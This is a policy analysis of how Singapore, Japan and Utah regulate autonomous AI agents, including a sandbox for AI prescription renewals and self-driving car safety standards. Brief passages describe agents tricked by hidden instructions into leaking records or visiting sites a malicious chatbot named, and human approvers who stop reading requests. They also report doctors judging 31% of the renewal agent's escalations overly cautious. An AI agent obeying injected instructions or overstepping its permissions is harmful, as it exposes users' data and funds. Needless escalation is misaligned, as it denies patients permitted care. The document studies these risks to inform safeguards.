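The severity of harm depends largely on what the agent can reach and change. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, though it may leak what it reads. Harm is also more severe when an action cannot be undone. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it cannot recall an email that a customer has already read. Harm is more likely when an agent plans its own steps, because it is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure. Access to outside systems raises both likelihood and severity, because it exposes the agent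 to hidden instructions and gives a manipulated agent somewhere to send the data.

Suppose a hotel uses an agent to answer guests' emails. If the agent can search all 20,000 guest records, a fraudster who tricks it might obtain them all. The hotel could instead have its software open only the booking that matches the sender's address, so the same trick would reveal only the fraudster's own details. It could also block refunds above £50 and remove the agent's web access. The agent could still answer nearly every email but could do much less harm.

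Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. It adds that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and that each agent should have its own identity so that investigators can trace its actions. Where possible, software should enforce the limits, because an agent may ignore or misread a written instruction. When Google and Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would, an agent filling in applications for social assistance often included personal details the application did not need. Another sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to. A list of permitted sites would have blocked those visits whatever the agent had concluded.

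Limits can work even for payments. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a maximum for the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The agent has no access to salaries or account numbers, so no hidden instruction can make it reveal them. If the payroll came to $500,000 and the maximum were 5% higher, the agent could overspend by at most $25,000 by mistake.

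The list of risk factors is less helpful when several factors combine. An agent that can only read private files or only browse the web may be safe, but one that can do both can leak the files. IMDA mentions such interactions but gives no rule for scoring them. Liu and colleagues do give a rule for groups of agents, which assigns each group the risk tier of its most dangerous member. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain and leaves the company to judge whether it is tolerable. Providers make a similar judgement under the EU's AI Act, but a national authority can challenge it.

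### A help desk with three tiers

One of the framework's case studies shows this method in use, from risk assessment to daily operation. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, replaced its own help desk software with an agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before launch, it scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, then used the scores to sort the requests into three tiers.

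| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the employee who asked confirms; a reviewer audits a sample later |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

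Suppose an employee reports that sales figures have stopped reaching the accounting system. The agent classifies this as a Tier 2 request, checks the logs, queries both systems and writes a summary with the probable cause and a proposed repair. The agent carries out the repair only after an engineer has read the summary and approved the repair. If the repair involved a change to security settings, an engineer would have to make it.

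Invented figures can illustrate how much of the agent's benefit is lost by using the tiers. Suppose the desk receives 1,000 requests a month, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to handle a request or five minutes to review the agent's proposal. Without the agent, the work takes 333 hours. With the three tiers, it takes 58 hours, of which engineers spend 25 reviewing proposals in Tier 2 and 33 handling requests in Tier 3. Letting the agent propose changes in Tier 3 as well would save only another 25 hours, so Dayos gives up little by keeping it away from the most dangerous tasks. Requiring an engineer's approval in Tier 1 would add 50 hours, nearly doubling the engineers' work, to check the least dangerous tasks.

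Dayos treats everything in Tier 1 as reversible, which is doubtful for password resets. An intruder who poses as an executive and gets a new password can read the executive's email within minutes, and changing the password back does not undo that. The employee's confirmation doesn't help if the intruder is the one confirming, and the audit comes too late. Sending new passwords only to a phone number already on file would help more. Dayos also reports no error rate and sells the platform the agent runs on, so the case is better evidence that a company can build such limits than that Dayos put them in the right place.

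### Do people read what they approve?

Singapore relies mainly on human approval for tasks that fall between those an agent can do freely and those it must not do, much as EU law relies on human oversight of high-risk systems. IMDA recommends approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, and when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can also set their own thresholds for approval.

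One problem is automation bias. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes this as trusting an automated system too much because it has worked well before. Another problem is approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests stop reading them. A better agent may make automation bias worse, because a reviewer who has seen 500 sensible proposals has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

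The best measurements come from programmers, whose agents often ask for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. According to jc-aiwiki, an online collection of notes on AI research, the 99.9th percentile for how long agents worked independently rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

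Trust is only one possible reason for the trend. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that the default setting at the time required users to approve every action, so some may have been adjusting the product to suit their preferences. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. But Anthropic has since made automatic checks the default on most plans, so agents probably now ask for approval less often than these figures suggest.

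An approval rate of 93% could mean that people approve requests without reading them, or that most requests are harmless. Imagine two reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. One reads carefully and rejects 18 dangerous requests and 52 harmless ones. The other rejects 70 at random and catches one or two of the dangerous ones. Both approve 93%. IMDA suggests that companies track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they answer, but the first measure would be the same for both reviewers. A company could learn more by planting dangerous requests among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers stop.

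As users gain experience, the rate at which they interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt more when something seems unusual. They appear to be replacing approval of each step with general supervision. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's researchers therefore argue against requiring approval for every action, which they think would cause friction without making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from less friction, but its argument is persuasive for programming, where a user can usually undo a bad edit. It is much weaker for bank transfers, which may be complete before anyone can interrupt.

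All this weakens the claim that approval preserves both safety and benefit. The earlier shopping agent example assumed that approval prevented nine tenths of disasters. Approval was then the best policy if the yearly chance of disaster without it was between 0.13% and 4.6%. If tired users stopped only half of the disasters, that range would shrink to between 0.24% and 0.92%. At a 3% chance, the supervised agent would lose £104m a year instead of gaining £16m, and the regulator should refuse it. A spending cap works equally well when the user isn't paying attention.

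Approval is still useful if companies ask for it less often. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, lets its coding agent read files freely but requires it to get permission before editing them or running commands. The agent explains complicated commands in plain language, and a suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has allowed similar ones before. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, lets programmers run agents in isolated environments where some commands need no approval. It started with its own staff and low-risk systems, and blocked connections to outside tools until it had built controls for them. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals removes doctors' review in stages.

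### Japan lets officials judge the risk

Singapore mostly limits what an agent may do, but Japan's rules for agents inside its own government also limit who may use the more powerful ones. On 20 October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency began offering agents to about 180,000 officials on a platform called Gennai, according to *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始* (春夏冬, 2026). Officials can use the simpler tool, Agent Chat, once they accept a warning. A more autonomous tool, planned for around December, can run commands and link hundreds of steps. Only officials who pass a check of their AI skills and get a manager's confirmation may use it.

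The rules encourage officials to use AI actively rather than avoid it excessively. But officials may not copy unchecked output into official documents, run a process they don't understand, or use AI to infer a person's undeclared beliefs. They must stop an agent at once if it behaves abnormally.

Le Fil IA's *Agents IA* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that the rules set only two levels of risk and let the user decide which applies. An official who thinks a use is likely to be high-risk must set out the dangers and safeguards and report them to the ministry's head of AI. This system is simple, and the official usually knows the task best. However, an official in a hurry has a reason to choose the lower level, and automation bias can distort this judgement as easily as it distorts an approval. Dayos avoided the problem by classifying each type of request before anyone was waiting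 for an answer.

### What a voluntary framework can achieve

Singapore's digital ministry says its approach is meant to provide guardrails while leaving space for innovation. IMDA also expects companies to adopt agents with more confidence once they know how to manage the risks. Because the framework is only advice, IMDA was able to revise it within four months, adding new risk factors and examples from named companies. Lawyers already take the framework seriously, and the law firm Baker McKenzie tells companies that deploy agents to start defining clear limits on permissions immediately.

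Voluntary advice works best when a company bears the losses from its own mistakes. Dayos has a strong reason to keep a faulty agent away from its own security settings. The maker of the shopping agent has less reason to be careful. If the company is worth £100m, it can lose no more than that in a £10 billion disaster. At a yearly chance of 0.5%, the company's expected loss is £0.5m, while the total expected loss is £50m. Approval that cut the risk by 90% would save the company only £0.45m a year, so it would not introduce approval if that cost it £2m a year in lost commission. Following IMDA's advice, it could honestly conclude that the remaining risk was tolerable, because most of that risk falls on other people.

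Japan's experience with its general AI law supports the same conclusion. The law lets the government investigate AI companies but not punish them, and *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (정, 2026) reports criticism that this makes it ineffective. In October ministers were considering fines for companies that neglect protection against cyberattacks or defy investigators. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that by late November the government planned to revise the law. The government is also keeping voluntary guidance. *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a plan to update the national guidelines for businesses in March 2027, with advice on minimal permissions and emergency stops for agents.

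Singapore would also need better evidence to know whether its advice works. The companies in IMDA's case studies volunteered, and companies seldom choose to share their failures. They don't have to tell IMDA how many agents exceeded their limits or how many bad requests a reviewer approved. IMDA could ask for those numbers from every company that wants its example in the next version of the advice.

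## Utah: a supervised trial of an AI that renews prescriptions

In Utah, a company whose AI agent renews prescriptions has to tell the state every month how often doctors disagreed with the agent. Singapore can only ask companies for such numbers, but Utah can require them because the agent would be practising medicine without a licence if the state hadn't given the company permission.

The agent belongs to Doctronic, which also sells video appointments with doctors for $39. Patients running out of a drug can ask the agent for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Utah announced the trial in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* described the agent as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

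### How the sandbox works

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can relax a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months and extend this twice. The agency that enforces the rule must also agree. For Doctronic, that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors. The office can end a trial at any time, for any reason. Federal law still applies in full, and patients keep their right to sue.

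The office must audit companies during their trials. Its annual report to the legislature, due by the end of November, includes any changes to the law that it recommends. Utah runs its trials largely to find out whether a rule should change, whereas good results in an EU sandbox do not move a system to a lower tier.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* requires applicants to describe from the start how their product should affect the cost of health care, access to it and equity, and what evidence there is that the product works. Doctronic's evidence was thin. Its proposal, included in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, cites a study by its own scientists of 500 online consultations. The agent's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment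 plan in 99.2%, but these were urgent care cases, not renewals. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) mentions only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, in which an algorithm prescribed a drug that suppresses the immune system and doctors could veto its prescriptions.

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from the Associated Press). The state instead let the trial begin on weak evidence, with a doctor checking every case. This is reasonable if the state removes the checks only when the evidence justifies it.

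### From every case to a sample

The agreement covers about 190 common drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptive pills and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injections and short courses of antibiotics. The agent may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The agent compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. If nothing seems wrong, it renews the prescription. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It must also do so whenever the patient or the pharmacist asks.

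Doctors' oversight decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors check a sample of 5 to 10% each month. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the doctor starts as an approver and becomes an observer. The office has to approve the move out of the first phase, but the agreement doesn't specify how good the results must be. For example, it lists how often the agent's decisions match doctors' as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

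The sample in the third phase would reveal common mistakes quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Doctors who check 5% of them would find a dangerous one about every ten months, by which time the agent would have issued about 20 of them.

A doctor's name appears on every renewal in every phase, though in the later phases that doctor may never have looked at the case. The office states that these doctors remain responsible and that their licensing standards are unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement of October 2025. Under that agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber when the doctor has no direct contact with the patient, although a patient could still sue.

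### The memorandum of 6 May

Critics of the trial objected that the agent can renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but it would not show that a recent blood test found failing kidneys. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to the record a condition of the trial. The memorandum is a rare written account of how a regulator weighed one agent's risks against its benefits.

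The office accepted that a doctor with a full record would make better decisions, but it compared the agent with the ways Americans actually get renewals. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little attention to each. Online doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist who has only the pharmacy's own records can give an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. The office concluded that requiring the agent to obtain full records would hold it to a standard that several of these channels do not meet.

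The office then pointed out weaknesses in its own comparison. Pharmacists may know their customers, and emergency doctors can examine their patients. The agent also specialises in long-term illness, where outdated information is most dangerous. The comparison also contains no error rates. The office conceded that there are only limited national data on how carefully clinics review renewals. Evidence that clinics are often hasty does not show how many patients they harm, so the office could not say whether the agent would harm more or fewer.

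Refusing renewals can also harm patients. The office cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, and that this adds $100bn to $300bn to health spending. These figures cover every reason for missing a drug, including side effects and forgetfulness. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, which he says includes being unable to afford the drug. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so on these figures friction would cause some 375 deaths a year there. The agent can prevent a death only if the patient's prescription has run out, the drug is on its list and the patient is willing to use a website. Preventing even a tenth of the 375 would be a large benefit,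 but the office had no estimate of how many the agent could prevent.

It set out three options.

| Option | What Doctronic must do | Main drawback, according to the office |
|---|---|---|
| A | Renew only if it can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free video appointment | Some patients lose access |
| B | Recommend both, and record the reason if the patient declines | Some renewals go ahead without a record |
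| C | Nothing new | The agent still lacks information, and nobody learns why records are hard to obtain |

The office chose option B for three reasons. It thought option A would add little safety, because the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most and because doctors were checking every renewal. It also found the agent's information comparable to that of other channels. Finally, it expected the trial to produce valuable data, including on why patients decline.

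The first reason is the weakest. In the same memorandum, the office asks for recent blood tests before the agent renews certain drugs on the list, so the list still includes some medicines for which records matter. Doctors also check renewals in advance only in the first phase, although the condition was meant for the whole trial. The argument about data is stronger, since nobody can measure the agent's safety without letting it work. But the current patient takes the risk for knowledge that benefits the state and future patients. Utah partly addresses this by requiring the patient's consent.

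The office may also have overestimated how much option A would reduce access. It notes that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and so perhaps no record to retrieve. Under option A, those people could still have used the agent after a free video appointment. Only patients who could not or would not either retrieve a record or attend an appointment would have lost access.

The office did not estimate how many patients who refuse both the record search and the appointment would stop taking their medicine under option A, or how many would receive an unsafe drug under option B. Those two numbers would have made the choice much easier. Suppose 100 patients refuse both. Under option A, the agent turns them away, and perhaps 10 stop taking their medicine. Under option B, all 100 get their renewals, and perhaps 5 receive a drug that a record would have shown to be unsafe. Option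 B is then better if the 10 missed medicines do more harm than the 5 unsafe ones. Following up the patients who decline could provide both numbers.

### Liability and riskier drugs

The office also proposed changes to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted to delete the malpractice clause and to remove the denial and the cap for renewals. Such terms give a company less reason to be careful because patients bear the losses from its mistakes. The office now states that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance for AI-related malpractice or insure themselves.

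For several drugs, it proposed limits that depend on how each one can do harm:

- Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, should come off the list.
- Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the agent should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery. A single "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that.
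- The agent should never renew a short course of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor at 60 days and then every quarter.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.

These conditions keep most of the benefit. A patient on a blood thinner still avoids several appointments a year but cannot renew the drug indefinitely without a doctor noticing any change in their kidney function. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from the trial.

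### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. On first review, doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those, which brought the share of recommended renewals that at least one doctor found appropriate to 97%. Doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

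For every 100 requests, the agent recommended 72 renewals and escalated the other 28. The first doctor questioned between six and seven of the recommended renewals, and the second doctor still had doubts about roughly two. About 19 of the escalations were justified and 9 were unnecessary.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so their employer had an interest in the result. The method behind the 97% figure also favored the agent. A second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The second doctor sided with the agent in about two thirds of those cases. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the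 agent about as often as with each other. This supports the agent, but it also shows that one doctor's opinion is an imprecise measure.

Agreement between the doctors and the agent also doesn't prove that a renewal was safe, because the doctors relied on information the agent had collected. If a patient on a blood thinner forgets to mention a stomach ulcer, the agent and the doctor can agree and both be wrong. The doctors were also subject to automation bias, since they were checking a recommendation rather than making a fresh decision.

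Each unnecessary escalation makes renewal less convenient for a patient. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If tuning eliminated only the 9 unnecessary escalations, the system would renew 81 requests in 100 instead of 72. But a looser threshold would probably also let through some of the 19 cases that did need a doctor, and only further testing would show how many. The office would like less overcaution in the long term but is not "rushing to see that happen", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

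### The rule of three

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctors had rated the cases in which they disagreed with the agent as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". How reassuring this is depends on the number of cases, but news reports give the five-month results only as percentages, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The best guide to its size is the agreement's original plan for 250 patients in the first phase, which was still under way when the five-month results came out.

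Statisticians have a shortcut for judging a clean record, called the rule of three. Suppose that every renewal has the same probability, p, of causing serious harm. The chance that n renewals in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

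p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one serious harm in n renewals would be more than 95%.

| Renewals without serious harm | Upper bound on the rate | Serious harms this would mean in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (the original first phase) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (the first two phases) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A clean record over 250 renewals is therefore compatible with any rate of serious harm from zero to 1,200 cases per 100,000 renewals. The real rate is probably far below the upper bound, since most of the drugs are fairly safe, but the trial itself would not show that. If the sample was smaller than 250, the bound is higher.

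Even this calculation is too favourable to the agent, because a doctor approved each renewal in the first phase, so the clean record reflects the doctors' work as well as the agent's. Judging the agent alone requires counting the dangerous recommendations that doctors stopped. The company's reviewers reported none above "minor-to-moderate", so the same bound applies if they recognised every danger. The rule also assumes that somebody notices each harm. Doctronic must report the bad outcomes it becomes aware of, but it may not learn of a patient who bleeds six weeks later and goes to a hospital that has never heard of the company.

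Drugs also differ in their risks, so hundreds of clean renewals of allergy pills are little evidence that the agent can safely renew blood thinners. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs. If the 250 renewals were spread evenly over nine classes, each would have about 28, and the upper bound for each would be roughly 10%. The office has since changed the agreement so that each group of drugs leaves the first phase only after 250 prescriptions within that group. If the groups match the nine classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance, and the bound for each group will fall to 1.2%. This is an improvement, and it has little downside for patients because the agent continues to work while doctors check it.

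### The medical board asks for suspension

Before the results appeared, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, had asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. In their letter of 20 April, they complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, later told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

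The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, but invited it to review the data and help assess future proposals. In Cabrera's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026), Pavelle said that Doctronic was following the process as designed.

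Each side chose a comparison that suited its case. The board compared the agent with a doctor who thinks carefully about every refill, while the office's memorandum compared it with a system in which many doctors give refills less thought. The state's reply was convincing for the first phase, when patients had at least as much protection as in a busy clinic, but less convincing for the later phases, which were the purpose of the trial. The board's complaint about being left out was also fair, since it could have raised the danger of flecainide before launch instead of months later.

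Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, attributes the doctors' opposition mainly to economic fears. Doctors do have an economic interest in keeping renewals, but that does not make Smith wrong about ulcers and blood thinners. The office accepted much of the clinical criticism. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

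No federal regulator has settled whether Doctronic's agent needs federal authorisation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, told the Associated Press that it has not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic regards its agent as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. Medical devices normally have to satisfy the FDA, and doctors a licensing board, but the agent started work after satisfying only the office, the licensing division and the experts they consulted.

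### More trials and outside evaluators

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The pilots cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Nolla Health's acne agent goes further than Doctronic's because it can diagnose a patient and start treatment. It may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and it must block or escalate cases that are severe or that involve children or patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

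The rules for pilots in which an AI starts new treatments are stricter and more exact than those for Doctronic's original pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the agent must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that bars it from continuing. Later reviews must sample at least 10% of cases. Any critical failure or severe injury must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns the agent to full review by doctors.

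Whether Doctronic's agent would pass a 95% agreement test depends on how agreement is defined. It would fail at 91% if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but pass at 97% if either doctor's did. The requirement to miss no hard stops also needs to account for how many patients should trigger one. Suppose an agent handles 300 acne patients, only 30 of whom should trigger a hard stop. Even if it catches all 30, by the rule of three its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

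Outside evaluators address the most obvious flaw in the first results. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a critique from March, noted that the state then had no plans for an independent evaluation. The office has since started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data. Auditing firms and academic health organisations now examine records of decisions in the treatment pilots and try to break the agents' safeguards, and approved evaluators will vet new proposals. These attacks are worth repeating because an early one on Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, although the office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

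### What the trial can show about benefit

The office admitted after three months that it had no robust evidence of benefit. It had put safety first and planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. It had heard that patients liked being able to use the agent at any hour and in several languages. Pavelle later told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", which suggests that people find the agent convenient but does not show that it improves their health.

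The trial can measure some benefits well. The agreement requires Doctronic to track how long each request takes to reach the pharmacy and, in the third phase, to survey patients. The trial can also show how many requests need no doctor. But doctors review every renewal in the first two phases, so the trial cannot show that the AI saves them much time until the third.

The larger claims are that patients will take their medicines more reliably, stay out of hospital and cost less to treat. The trial as designed cannot test these claims because it has no comparison group. People who seek out an online renewal may be unusually organised or have unusually poor access to doctors, and the office warns of an unknown bias in who uses the agent. If 85% of them kept taking their medicine, nobody could tell how many would have done so without the agent.

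The trial may also miss some of the people with most to gain. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) points out that patients must start the process themselves, online, with a photograph of an old label. This excludes people who are uncomfortable with technology and does not help those who discover at the pharmacy that their prescription has lapsed. Convenient renewals could also lead to missed diagnoses, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems, as Stanford Law School notes. The benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement would not detect a missed diagnosis.

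A randomised trial could answer the question about adherence. Utah could take patients whose prescriptions are about to expire, offer half of them the agent, and use pharmacy records to see who still has their medicine six months later. If 70% normally do and the offer raised this to 75%, about 1,250 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Doctronic's original first two phases combined would have covered only enough patients for one of these groups. Hospital visits are rarer, so Utah would need about 28,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from 5% to 4.5% in the share of patients who visit a hospital.

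## Self-driving cars: the human driver as the standard

Regulators can compare self-driving cars with human drivers, whose crashes police and insurers have recorded for decades. Utah's trial lacks such a comparison. Self-driving cars also have the longest record on public roads of any autonomous machine. Google began its project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, has offered driverless taxi rides to the public since 2020. Its cars do all the driving within a set area.

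Risks and benefits are easier to weigh for self-driving cars than for most agents. The main risk of a self-driving car is that it crashes, and a large part of its benefit is that it avoids crashes a human driver would have had. A regulator can subtract the crashes it causes from the crashes it avoids, without deciding how many hours of saved time make up for an injury.

### Average drivers and careful ones

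A German ethics commission of experts appointed by the transport minister set out an early version of the rule in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a set of 20 guidelines. Its second rule, quoted in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), is that licensing is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. The third rule accepts the risks that technology cannot remove, as long as the balance stays positive. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission also considered automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than people do. The same comparison can therefore justify either banning automated driving or a duty to introduce it.

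Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The transport secretary must have regard to these principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The UK government expects the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

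An average driver and a careful driver are different standards, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose these drivers cover 10% of all miles and have 40% of all crashes. The others have 60% of the crashes in 90% of the miles, so their crash rate is two thirds of the average. A car that crashes 20% less often than the average driver would have a positive balance of risks, but it would crash 20% more often than the careful drivers and fail the British test.

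The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft principles, lists three standards that the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and anything safer than the average driver. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard and others because they doubted that the cars could meet this one. In workshops, members of the public accepted the "competent and careful" standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

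The department proposes to require only that self-driving cars drive as safely as careful human drivers. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that may save lives. It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British fleets will be too small for years to show whether cars meet such a target, local crash records are unreliable, and crash statistics become available only after a car has been authorised.

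The draft instead describes how a careful driver behaves. A self-driving car should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, stay within the conditions it was designed for and interact safely with emergency services. British examiners have adapted the framework they use for human driving tests. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Officials can test behaviour before launch. The department assumes that good behaviour will lead to fewer crashes, but only experience on the road can confirm that. The law therefore requires the transport secretary to assess the whole fleet's performance every year.

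### How many miles are enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. They started from the American traffic death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, which also limited what Utah could learn from its first 250 renewals, a fleet must drive about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

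Showing that the cars are better takes far longer. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than human drivers', they would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. If it were only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving before release. They recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as evidence comes in. Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that aerospace researchers had published forerunners of this work almost 25 years earlier.

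Waymo's fleet is now much larger than RAND's hypothetical one. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and at its recent pace of over 4 million miles a week it would have passed 275 million in early July. That distance is enough under RAND's method only if the fleet has had no deaths. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

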